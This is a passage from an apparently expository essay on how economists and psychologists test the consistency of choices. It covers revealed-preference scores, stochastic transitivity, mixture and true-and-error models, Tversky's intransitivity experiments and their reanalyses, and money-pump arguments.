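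More choices give more chances for a violation, but there are other reasons to doubt that people waste half their money. A household buys only a few of its products on any one day, so 98% of the prices needed for the comparisons are missing. Crawford and Pless fill each gap with a random draw from that product's recorded prices, and average the results of 1,000 such draws. This is a reasonable way to use incomplete data, but a perfectly consistent household could score below 1 if the draws make a product look cheap on a day when it was expensive.

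Daily choices also depend on what is already in the cupboard. Crawford and Pless say their approach allows for someone who buys paper towels one day and soap another, but it does so only if the prices happen not to produce a circle. Suppose towels cost 20 and soap 15 on the day she runs out of towels, and the prices are reversed on the day she runs out of soap. She buys what she needs each time, and her CCEI is 0.75. The violation would disappear if the options were described as "towels when there are none left" and "towels when there are plenty".

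They argue that the scores measure something real because the scores correlate with people's answers to a questionnaire. Households whose main shopper reported more stress or more worry about money had somewhat higher scores, even after adjusting for age, income and other circumstances. Random noise in the prices wouldn't produce that pattern. But the questionnaire and the households' circumstances together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. Education didn't matter, and higher incomes went with slightly lower scores in one analysis, contrary to the American study and the Dutch experiment. The studies therefore differ even on who is less consistent.

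### Does a person's score repeat?

If a CCEI measures something lasting about a person, she should get a similar score when she retakes the test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Reliability of Individual Economic Rationality Measurements*, using eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. In their own experiments, people made hypothetical decisions about giving money to a friend, and the share that reached the friend varied from round to round, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. The other datasets ranged from risky bets to choices about food. Nitsch wrote in *why it pays be sceptical about behaviour tests*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, that the tests' ability to tell one person from another was "moderate to poor".

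Nitsch and colleagues found that reliability was low mainly because people differ so little in consistency, not because the tests are especially imprecise. For example, suppose people's true scores have an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and each test adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.03. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, which here is 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.31. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.06, the same test would have a reliability of 0.80.

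With the lower reliability, someone who scores 0.89 should expect about 0.93 next time, because much of her low score was probably bad luck. Someone whose true score is 0.96 would fail more than one test in three if the pass mark were 0.95. An employer or a court that relied on a single test would misjudge many people. The average score of a thousand people could still be very accurate, so low reliability is much less of a problem for the claim that people in general are nearly consistent.

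Chen and colleagues asked whether scores carry over from one setting to another. They worked with a Chinese supermarket chain and had 24 months of purchase records for each customer. In their experiment, 1,055 regular customers each made 22 choices between risky accounts. The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated, so customers who chose more consistently between accounts did not tend to buy meat and vegetables more consistently. The money pump index and the Houtman–Maks measure gave the same result.

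The almost equal averages are misleading too. When Chen and colleagues applied the shuffling test, it rejected randomness at the 5% level for 77% of the people in the experiment, but for only 23% of the same people in the supermarket. A CCEI of about 0.94 was therefore good evidence of consistency in the experiment but weak evidence in the supermarket.

A second experiment, with 302 other customers, compared three kinds of choice. Scores for risky choices had a correlation of 0.41 with scores for sharing money and 0.31 with scores for choosing food. When Chen and colleagues split four years of supermarket purchases into two pairs of years, the scores for the two pairs were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 to 0.19 depending on how they paired the years.

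The mismatch between the supermarket scores and the experimental ones is more likely to arise because consistency isn't a single ability, the explanation Chen and colleagues favour, than because the measures are unreliable. These weak correlations do point to low reliability, which limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything. But a measure with a reliability of 0.15 can still have a correlation of up to about 0.39 (the square root of 0.15) with a perfectly reliable one, and a sample of 1,055 people was large enough to detect a correlation well below that. If consistency isn't a single ability, the link between scores and wealth in the Dutch study may have more to do with skills that help in an experiment with numbers and risk than with how sensibly people shop.

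Aguiar and Kashaev cite Nitsch and colleagues' results as a reason not to score individuals, and use GARP for forecasting instead. They took a computer model that forecasts series of numbers and trained it further on the choices of 40,000 simulated shoppers who all satisfied GARP. It then predicted the choices of the 154 people in the three-account experiment, most of whom violated GARP. The extra training reduced its errors by 31% for the next choice, and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. So a theory that is false of most people in a group may still help predict their choices. Some of the improvement may come from learning how demand responds to prices, which does not require full consistency.

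### Blaming the record

A small violation may come from errors in the record rather than from the shopper. In 1985, Varian developed a test that allows for errors in the recorded quantities. It treats the shopper as inconsistent only if errors of a plausible size couldn't explain the violation. The observer therefore has to know something about the errors.

Both of our records violate GARP because the first bundle has more than 3⅓ kilos of rice and the second has more than 3⅓ kilos of beans. Suppose that the amounts spent are right, and that the clerk's errors in these two weights are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To have at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a shopper's consistency, the observer should reject it only if both weights exceed 3⅓ kilos by more than 1.645σ. In the record with the large violation, each weight exceeds 3⅓ kilos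 by 667 grams, so the observer can reject consistency if σ is below about 405 grams. In the other record, each exceeds it by 67 grams, so σ has to be below about 40 grams. The observer could reject consistency in both records if the clerk used kitchen scales, but perhaps in neither if the clerk guessed the weights by eye.

Echenique, Lee and Shum assume instead that the errors are in the prices. This makes sense for supermarket data, where the recorded price is the shelf price even when a customer pays less with a coupon. They assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ for every price. They also assume that an extra dollar would have been worth the same to the shopper on each occasion. Under these assumptions, errors alone will produce a money pump profit above 1.645 × σ × √2 × d no more than 5% of the time, where d is the distance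 between the two bundles.

For (4,2) and (2,4), the profit is 4 and d is √8, so the observer can reject consistency if σ is below about 0.61. For the small violation, the profit and the distance are both ten times smaller, so the limit is the same. Both shoppers would have been consistent if both foods had really cost 1.5 in both weeks. Explaining the large violation therefore takes errors ten times as large as explaining the small one if the errors are in the weights, but errors of the same size if they are in the prices.

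The assumption about the value of a dollar also matters. The Thanksgiving shopper's choices fit a utility function, but they violate this assumption because she bought more food when it was more expensive. Echenique, Lee and Shum think the assumption is reasonable for groceries, since needs change little from month to month.

When they applied the test to the 494 households, they set σ at 1.11 cents per unit, the standard deviation of the coupon discounts in the data. At the 5% level, the test didn't reject consistency for any of the violations. They had to reduce σ to a fifth of that value before it rejected consistency for about 5% of them. This supports their view that the violations are small, but it is weak evidence that the households were consistent, because the test uses an upper limit on what errors could do and so rejects too rarely. The normal distribution also fits the price errors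 only roughly. Customers paid exactly the shelf price in 86% of transactions, so most of the errors were zero and a few were large.

Victor Aguiar and Nail Kashaev published a more general approach in 2021. It covers any model that can be stated as a set of conditions on the last unit bought, such as that its value to the shopper matches its price. They mainly consider departures from those conditions caused by measurement error, and they mostly study choices over time. Every approach must restrict the errors in some way. If errors could be of any size and kind, any inconsistent record could be a consistent one recorded with errors, and the observer could never reject consistency.

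An observer also can't easily tell errors in the record from changes in the shopper. Echenique, Imai and Saito measure how far a person's choices under risk are from expected utility by the size of the disturbance needed to explain them. They prove that the disturbance can equally well be a mistake in the recorded prices, a random shift in the person's tastes, or a shift in her beliefs about what will happen. The calculation gives the same number whether her tastes shifted or her preferences were stable and the prices were recorded wrongly, so the observer has to check the price tags or watch her make the same choice again.

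## How can an inconsistent agent be told from a variable one?

Agents often choose differently when they face the same choice again, and Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, noted that people do so even when the circumstances seem the same in every relevant respect. The customer who takes onion over pineapple seven times in ten may still have a choice probability, which is how often she would take onion if she could face the same choice repeatedly under the same conditions. To test her choices for transitivity, an observer has to restate the axiom in terms of probabilities, which can be done in more than one way.

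### Two versions of transitivity

If an agent has one fixed ranking but makes errors, on each pair less than half the time, then the option she chooses more often from each pair will be the one she ranks higher. Weak stochastic transitivity is based on this idea. It requires that if P(ab) ≥ ½ and P(bc) ≥ ½, then P(ac) ≥ ½, where P(ab) is the probability that the agent chooses a from the menu {a, b}.

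In a mixture model, the agent's choices vary because its ranking changes over time, not because it makes errors. The ranking is transitive at every moment, and P(ab), the probability of choosing a over b, is the share of the time that a ranks above b.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two of three places: the alumni centre (a), the business library (b) and the coffee shop (c). She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays the order by distance is abc, on Wednesdays bca, and on Fridays cab. The table shows what she picks from each pair.

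| Her ranking | a or b | b or c | c or a |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | b | a |
| bca | b | b | c |
| cab | a | c | c |

If an agent ranks three options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b on a third of days each, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 2/3. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive. The same arithmetic produces Condorcet's paradox in political theory, where three voters with these rankings produce a circular majority.

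A mixture of rankings can't produce just any probabilities, however. In a single ranking, at most two of the statements "a is above b", "b is above c" and "c is above a" are true, because all three together would make a circle. At least one is true, because otherwise the circle would run the other way. Averaging over the agent's rankings gives

1 ≤ P(ab) + P(bc) + P(ca) ≤ 2.

With five options or fewer, this condition is also sufficient. If it holds for every three options, some mixture of rankings produces exactly these probabilities. With six or more options, the probabilities must meet further conditions for such a mixture to exist.

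The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, which is the limit. A second adviser chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% of the time, and a over c 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and look much more sensible than hers. But P(ca) is 0.3, so his probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, and no mixture of rankings can produce them.

| Agent | P(ab) | P(bc) | P(ca) | Sum | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture condition |
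|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.0 | Violated | Satisfied |
| Second adviser | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.1 | Satisfied | Violated |
| Ranking abc, 10% errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.9 | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Mostly circular | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.7 | Violated | Violated |

Regenwetter and his co-authors joke that only the second adviser's rationality is in doubt, which is true only if nobody makes errors. He would produce the same figures if he had the fixed ranking abc and erred 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. So an agent can fail either version of transitivity while satisfying the other, and the observer has to decide beforehand whether variation comes from errors or from changes of mind.

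An observer who sees only one choice from each pair can tell hardly anything. Suppose the student records these choices, each on a randomly chosen day. The first adviser produces the circle "a over b, b over c, c over a" with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and the reverse circle with probability 1/27, so one record in three is circular. Someone who flips a coin for every choice produces a circle only one time in four.

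### How many repetitions it takes

Suppose that the trials are independent, that the observer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and that she wants 80% power. To show that the customer's probability of taking onion is above 0.5 when it is really 0.7, she needs about

((1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2)² ≈ 37

repetitions of that one pair. If the real probability is 0.55, she needs about 620. The pairs on which people vary most are therefore also the most expensive to test.

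To test for a circle, in which the agent tends to choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, an experimenter needs three pairs. Suppose the probabilities of these choices, P(ab), P(bc) and P(ca), are all 0.7. To reject weak stochastic transitivity, she has to show that each probability is above 0.5, and she needs about 56 repetitions of each pair to succeed with all three 80% of the time. To reject the mixture model, she has to show that their sum, 2.1, is above 2, which takes about 400 repetitions of each pair, or 1,200 choices. If all three probabilities are 0.8, about 23 repetitions of each pair are enough.

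If all three probabilities are 0.6, no number of repetitions can show whether the agent has a weak circular preference with a lot of noise or several transitive rankings. The probabilities sum to 1.8, which is compatible with both, so even knowing them exactly would not distinguish the two.

### What repetition does to the agent

All these figures hold only if each trial is an independent draw from the same probabilities. People violate this condition in different ways when they get tired, remember what they said or learn what they like.

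Tired people may choose more carelessly, so the probabilities late in a session differ from those at the start. Memory makes the trials less informative. If the customer partly copies her earlier answers, so that any two of her choices from the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, then 37 repetitions give only about as much information as eight independent ones. If she repeats her first answer every time, they give no more information than a single choice.

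Learning can create a circle out of nothing. Suppose a person's ranking is abc in the first week, bca in the second and cab in the third. If the experimenter asks about every pair equally often in every week, the pooled results look like the adviser's and satisfy the mixture condition. But if the experimenter asks only about a and b in the first week, b and c in the second, and c and a in the third, the person chooses a, then b, then c every time. The three probabilities seem to be 1, the sum is 3, and a test will reject the mixture model decisively, although she was never circular. So the experimenter has to mix up the order of the questions. (A person who likes variety causes a similar problem, unless the description of each option includes what she chose last.)

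The philosopher Donald Davidson ran a transitivity experiment in which, by his account, people chose between every pair from a small set of options and repeated the exercise over several weeks. Their choices became steadily more consistent, although they received no rewards or feedback. Davidson concluded that merely making choices changes later ones. An experimenter would therefore have judged these people inconsistent from the first session alone, but consistent from the later sessions. The results also don't show whether people were discovering preferences they already had or forming them as they chose.

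Researchers can sometimes read a language model's choice probabilities directly from its output, as Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did in *Do large language models rank moral values?* With people, economists sometimes observe many people once each instead of one person many times. The mixture is then across a population, and they test whether everyone in it has a transitive ranking, though not the same one. Youmbi (2024) applied this approach to a British survey of household spending in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*. The data contradicted a population of transitive consumers but fitted a population of consumers who satisfy only the weak axiom. Observing each person once avoids the effects of fatigue and memory, but the approach assumes that the spread of tastes in the population stays the same while prices change, and it doesn't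 identify any particular household as inconsistent.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. The psychologist Amos Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable circles, not how common they are. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
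| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave a gamble's prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, so they would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But they would choose e over a, because the difference in chances between those two is easy to see. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. An employer follows a similar rule if she hires the applicant with the higher intelligence test score unless the two scores are within three points of each other, in which case she hires the more experienced applicant.

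Eighteen Harvard students came to a first session, and Tversky invited back the eight who had mostly shown the expected pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose from every pair 20 times in all, with other gambles in between to make it harder to remember earlier answers. One choice in each session counted for real money.

The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in their choice proportions, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them. One participant explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the chances were close, and the better chance when they were far apart. This was the rule Tversky had in mind. When he asked whether it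 might lead to intransitivities, the participant replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The effect depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a short version with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 of them showed the circular pattern. With larger gaps between the chances of winning, only 6 did, and with smaller gaps between the prizes, 8 did. Tversky designed the original set to bring out intransitive preferences, so 13 in 36 isn't an estimate of how many people have them.

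Tversky thought that variability alone could not explain a violation of weak stochastic transitivity. The adviser's example shows that it can, if the variation comes from a changing ranking. But her ranking changed with her location, whereas Tversky's participants saw the same cards each week. To explain their choices with a mixture model, we have to assume that something in their minds varied much as her location did.

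### The reanalysis

Regenwetter and colleagues objected to Tversky's statistics as well as his definition. Tversky had compared his test statistic with a standard distribution that isn't valid when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne corrected the mistake and found that only one participant's violation was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

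They then tested the mixture condition on Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limit for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so significantly. The first participant exceeded it for six sets. For a, c and e, for example, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15. But with 20 repetitions of each pair, a person whose true probabilities satisfied the condition could easily have produced such results by chance, and the test gave a p-value of 0.34. Another participant exceeded the limit for only one set but had a lower p-value, 0.20, so the number of violations is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

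Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students in Illinois. The students chose from Tversky's gambles at updated prices, from a second set with equal expected values, and from a third with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student made 818 choices, including distractors. Two of the 54 sets of results (three for each student) violated the mixture condition significantly, and a 5% test would be expected to produce up to 2.7 such violations by chance. The researchers concluded that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences.

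The count slightly overstates the support for their case. Both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 1%. If everyone satisfied the mixture condition and the tests were independent, fewer than one in a hundred studies of this size would include a student with two such violations. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed an older experiment in which 4 of 12 birds significantly violated the condition, far more than chance would explain.

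Their test could also have missed many violations. They estimated its power by drawing 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from those that violate the condition, and it rejected 76.6% of them. But most of these sets violate the condition by a wide margin. For a single circle of three options with all three probabilities at 0.7, a test based on 20 repetitions of each pair has a power of only about 13%, so a student with moderately strong circular preferences would usually have passed.

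Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data in 2014 using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They compared each version of transitivity with a model that puts no restrictions on the probabilities. The table shows how many of Tversky's eight participants violated the condition according to each analysis. The row for the later methods comes from *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024).

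| Analysis | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 | – |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 | – |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | – | 1, and another on the borderline |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober | 6 | 3 |
| Later methods, in Ranyard and colleagues | 3 | – |

Every row uses the same choices. A significance test rejects transitivity only if the data are very unlikely under it, so with 20 repetitions the test usually doesn't reject it. A Bayes factor doesn't give transitivity this advantage, but its result depends on which probabilities are assumed likely under the rival model.

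Ranyard and colleagues point out that for five of Tversky's participants, a model that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and a model that violates it both fit well. Their paper uses Tversky's data and four replications to compare two explanations of intransitive choice with alternatives. One is a version of Tversky's rule of ignoring small differences. In the other, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and the weight of a difference isn't proportional to its size. For two thirds of the people about whom the models made predictions, one of these two explanations, in a form that implies violations of weak stochastic transitivity, fitted well and better than the alternatives. This comparison takes into account where the violations fall as well as how large they are, so it provides a kind of evidence for intransitivity that Regenwetter and colleagues'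 test couldn't. But the adviser also violated weak stochastic transitivity, so most of these people may, like the adviser, have had a transitive ranking at every moment. The stronger finding is that for most of a smaller group, the Bayes factors also counted strongly against the transitive models.

### Birnbaum's objections

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that the evidence against transitivity is "underwhelming" but thinks Regenwetter and colleagues used the wrong test. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he imagines a person who chooses from all three pairs in each of 100 blocks of trials. In 66 blocks she chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. In the other 34 she makes the opposite three choices. Her choices are circular in every block, yet she satisfies the mixture condition because the three proportions are each 0.66 and add up to 1.98. These proportions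 are almost the same as the adviser's. An observer can tell her from the adviser by looking at which choices occurred together, but Tversky's records no longer exist in a form that would allow this.

Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that a person draws a new ranking for every choice, so that each answer is independent of the last. Birnbaum checked this on their data by measuring how similar each student's choices were across repetitions of the gambles. For 15 of the 18 students, repetitions close together were more alike than repetitions far apart. If answers were independent and probabilities constant, a result that lopsided would have a probability of 0.004, so the students' preferences apparently drifted. In an experiment by Birnbaum and Jeffrey Bahra, a few people's choices agreed perfectly with one ranking for at least two blocks, and later agreed perfectly with the opposite ranking.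 If they had drawn one of these two rankings for each choice, with equal chances, all ten pairs in a block would have agreed with the same ranking only about once in 500 blocks.

Birnbaum also objects that the mixture model does not allow for mistakes. If a person lifts a gold coin of 100 grams and then one of 105 grams, he says, there is about a 20% chance that she will judge the lighter coin to be heavier, although she would always rather have more gold. A model without errors has to treat her choice of the lighter coin as a real preference for less gold.

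His alternative, the true-and-error model, assumes that the person has one set of true preferences throughout a block but makes independent errors when choosing. Those preferences may be transitive or circular, and they may change between blocks. To estimate the error rate, the experimenter asks about each pair twice in the same block. If the person errs with probability e, her two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% produces reversals in 18% of blocks.

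Birnbaum uses invented data to show how much this can matter. In 200 blocks, a person chooses a over b 79.5% of the time, b over c 60%, and c over a 40.5%. These sum to 1.8, which is well within the mixture condition. But 71 of the 200 blocks contain the circle "a over b, b over c, c over a", where independent choices would give about 55. The true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if her true preferences are circular in 66% of blocks and rank a first, c second and b third in the rest, with errors of about 20%, but no version with only transitive preferences fits.

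When Birnbaum and Roman Gutierrez applied this method, which can detect hidden circles, to 327 people choosing among gambles like Tversky's, they estimated that only about 1% were truly circular on the three gambles they examined. Birnbaum did find one suspicious case among the Illinois students, whom the mixture test had not flagged. This student made the same circle among four gambles in 12 of 20 repetitions. If the student had drawn a transitive ranking afresh for each choice, the probability of that circle would be at most (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32, and it would appear 12 or more times in 20 less than 1% of the time. But Birnbaum says the result may not be real, because five gambles contain five sets of four and he looked only after seeing the data.

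The true-and-error model assumes that a person's preferences stay the same within a block and that her errors are independent. If her preferences change within a block, the experimenter can mistake the change for an error or for circular preferences. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, her two answers will agree too often, so the experimenter will underestimate the error rate and mistake some errors for true preferences.

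### Response times

Choices alone can mislead an observer, even one who has seen thousands of them. Suppose a customer takes onion over pineapple in 60% of trials. In those trials onion seems slightly better to her, by 1 unit of utility, and in the other 40% pineapple seems much better, by 3 units. On average, pineapple seems better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units. If her preference is whatever is better for her once the noise averages out, she prefers pineapple, although she usually takes onion.

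*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses the time people take to choose as evidence of the margin between two options, because people generally decide faster when one seems much better than the other. The observer picks a time limit and counts how many trials ended in onion within it and how many ended in pineapple. If onion has the higher count at every time limit, it is ahead on average, whatever shape the noise has. The customer in the example fails this test because her quickest choices are all for pineapple, so the observer draws no conclusion.

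The method also handles the adviser correctly. Suppose her first choice on any day is worth 3 to her, her second 2 and her third 1. On the two days when she prefers a to b, the margin is 1. On the day when she prefers b to a, the margin is 2, so that is when she should decide fastest. The observer therefore can't conclude that she prefers a to b, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The reason is general. At any moment when the agent has a utility function u, the margins around a circle cancel:

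(u(a) − u(b)) + (u(b) − u(c)) + (u(c) − u(a)) = 0.

For any utility function u, the differences u(a) − u(b), u(b) − u(c) and u(c) − u(a) sum to zero. Their averages across a mixture of utility functions must also sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. If response times reveal that an agent on average prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no mixture of utility functions can explain its behaviour.

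Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two datasets and found that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity reflected genuinely circular preferences. This finding most directly challenges the view that variability explains nearly all such violations, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a given margin of preference leads to the same speed whichever option it favours. If the onion slice is nearest to the till and the customer grabs it whenever she isn't thinking, her fast choices of onion reflect only the slice's position. The second is that the noise averages to zero, which is partly a decision about what to call a preference. If onion always seems better to her than it really is, the method will record a preference for onion.

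### Valuations

The dispute about noise also applies to the common ratio effect, a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but when both chances are halved, most prefer the chance of $5 million.

Noise can reverse the majority even when everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility. Suppose 60% of people prefer the certain million by a margin of 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the other 40% prefer the gamble by a margin of 3 times. If the noise is normally distributed, about 56% of people will choose the certain million. Halving both chances halves everyone's margin but not the noise, so the people with the weaker preference make many more errors, and only 49% choose the 50% chance of $1 million. An observer who infers preferences from the two majorities will wrongly conclude that some people have contradictory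 preferences.

In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and co-authors proposed replacing the choices with pairs of valuations. For each pair of gambles, a participant states the amount of money that would make the two equally good. Someone who maximises expected utility should give the same amount for the original pair and for the version with lower chances. Noise will raise or lower her answers, but it can't create an average difference between them unless it systematically shifts one more than the other. In an online experiment with 900 people, the researchers found no systematic difference of the kind the effect would predict.

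This works only if the noise has no consistent direction and people have the same preferences when they name an amount as when they choose. The second assumption is doubtful, because psychologists have known for decades that people sometimes put a higher value on one gamble and then choose the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues used response times in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* and reached the opposite conclusion. In new experimental data, they found a systematic preference that noise could not explain. The two groups used different tasks and different assumptions about noise, so each could be right about its own data.

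### Asking people to reconsider

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) let people judge their own inconsistencies. Participants first said which rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, and their answers could affect their pay. Then they chose between lotteries. When participants' choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them reconsider. Many participants wanted to follow the rules, and many changed their choices to fit them.

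If a participant corrects her choice in this way because she saw what she really wanted, the original violation was probably a mistake. But she may have wanted to please the experimenter or to look sensible, and an abstract rule is easy to agree with. When Tversky explained transitivity to his participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. A revision also shows what the person is willing to stand by after the original choice, which may be a ranking she worked out only when someone pointed out the conflict.

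### Choosing to vary

An agent may also vary its choices on purpose. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) tested whether people do this by asking participants the same questions several times. Some repeats were separated by other questions, while others came in a row after participants were told that the question would repeat. In both cases, a large majority gave different answers to the same question. Some participants also paid a small fee to have a coin flip choose between two lotteries for them.

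Someone who gives different answers to a question she has just answered, knowing it is the same question, may want to randomise. Forgetting or a slow change of taste can't easily explain her answers. If the experimenter pays for one round picked at random, a participant who chooses a twice and b once has given herself a two-thirds chance of a and a one-third chance of b. To conclude that she did this deliberately, the experimenter has to assume that she understood how the payment worked and wasn't bored or indifferent. Paying for a coin flip to decide between a and b is better evidence that she wants to randomise, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay.

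Under expected utility, a coin flip between two options can't be better than both of them, so anyone who strictly prefers the flip to both violates the independence axiom, but not necessarily transitivity. Suppose that when a person chooses between a and b, her favourite option is a lottery that gives her a with probability 0.7 and b otherwise, and that she likes the same odds for b over c and for c over a. The three probabilities add up to 2.1, which is above the mixture condition's limit of 2, and an experimenter will prove this violation with enough repetitions. Her choices still fit one stable, transitive ranking of lotteries, in which those three lotteries tie for first place and a, b and c rank below them.

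## Does losing money to a trader prove inconsistency?

An observer who can't settle the question from a list of choices could try trading with the agent. In a money pump, each trade is acceptable to the agent, but together the trades return it to its starting point with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the example of an academic negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to her than $500, but she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. She starts with an offer of A. The dean charges her $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is back to her original offer and $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

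Philosophers use such stories to argue that circular preferences are irrational. They stipulate the agent's preferences and work out what she would lose. An observer who wants to test for consistency has to infer the preferences from the loss, and people lose money to traders for many reasons. For example, a dealer who knows that a share price is about to fall can sell someone the share today and buy it back for less after the fall. The buyer ends up with the same portfolio as before but less money, however consistent her preferences are. Gustafsson therefore counts a loss against the agent only if she knew the whole scheme in advance and the exploiter knew nothing that she didn't.

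Someone who loses money to a trader may have wanted what she paid for. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a traveller who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. In the forum discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, a commenter points out that someone who gets a small, hard-to-see benefit from each trade can look exactly like someone being money-pumped.

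### What the trader has to know

To plan a money pump, a trader has to know several things about the agent:

- which offer she will accept next
- that her preferences will stay the same until the circle closes
- that she won't see the scheme coming and refuse.

The last of these is hard to guarantee. Suppose that the dean charges only for the final swap, and that the academic knows all his planned offers. She can see that if she held B, she would pay $20 to get A. So when he offers to swap her C for B, she is choosing between keeping C and ending up with A minus $20. She prefers C, so she refuses. Knowing this, she trades A for C at the start and keeps it, and the dean gets nothing. Reasoning from the last choice to the first in this way is called backward induction.

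Her foresight also hides her circular preferences. The dean has seen her take C over A and then refuse to trade C for B. These choices fit a ranking with C at the top, although she prefers B to C.

Gustafsson describes another scheme that works on people with foresight. The dean announces that she can pay $20 now to keep A and end the negotiation. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C. She would accept C at the last stage, so at the stage before it she would take B, which she prefers to C. At the start she is therefore choosing between A minus $20 and B, and she prefers the first, so she pays. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Someone with a transitive ranking and the same foresight would never pay, because she would either refuse every offer and keep A or wait for the contract she liked better.

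The drawback of this scheme as a test is that the dean sees only one payment. That payment shows that her preferences are circular only if she understood the offers, believed him, and expected to choose later as she would now. Someone who was tired of haggling might also pay $20 to end the meeting.

For shopping records, economists can avoid these problems by imagining a trader who already knows every purchase, whereas a real trader has to forecast them. They do this for the money pump index. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) connects the amount that such an imagined trader could extract with how far the shopper falls short of maximising her utility.

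### Is an unpredictable agent safe?

The reader who thought that proofs of consistency require unrealistically predictable behaviour also claimed that messy, unpredictable preferences protect an agent from exploitation as well as coherent ones do. An agent who accepts each offer independently with probability q accepts three in a row with probability q³, which is 73% when q is 0.9 but 22% when q is 0.6. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence if the trader gets only one attempt and needs all three trades.

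How much a failed attempt costs the trader depends on what the agent is holding when she stops. Suppose the dean has to pay the academic's first year of extra salary himself. If she takes C and then refuses to trade, he has gained $20 and owes $1,000. If she stops at B, he has gained $40 and owes $500. If he gives up at her first refusal, his average profit per attempt is

60q³ − 980q(1 − q) − 460q²(1 − q).

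He loses about $82 when q is 0.9 and about $288 when q is 0.6. He breaks even only if she accepts about 96% of the time, so even a little unpredictability would make him lose money.

The pizza seller is in a much better position. His slices all cost him the same and he charges a penny for each swap, so he loses nothing when a customer refuses, and he can wait and repeat the offer. A customer whose tastes are circular needs an average of 3/q offers to go round once, which is about 3.3 when q is 0.9 and 5 when q is 0.6. The less predictable customer therefore loses money two thirds as fast as the other. A customer with a fixed ranking who makes no mistakes pays at most twice to reach her favourite slice, and then never pays again. So the reader's claim is false if the trader can repeat his offers at little cost and the customer keeps listening, though a real customer might walk away after the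 third offer.

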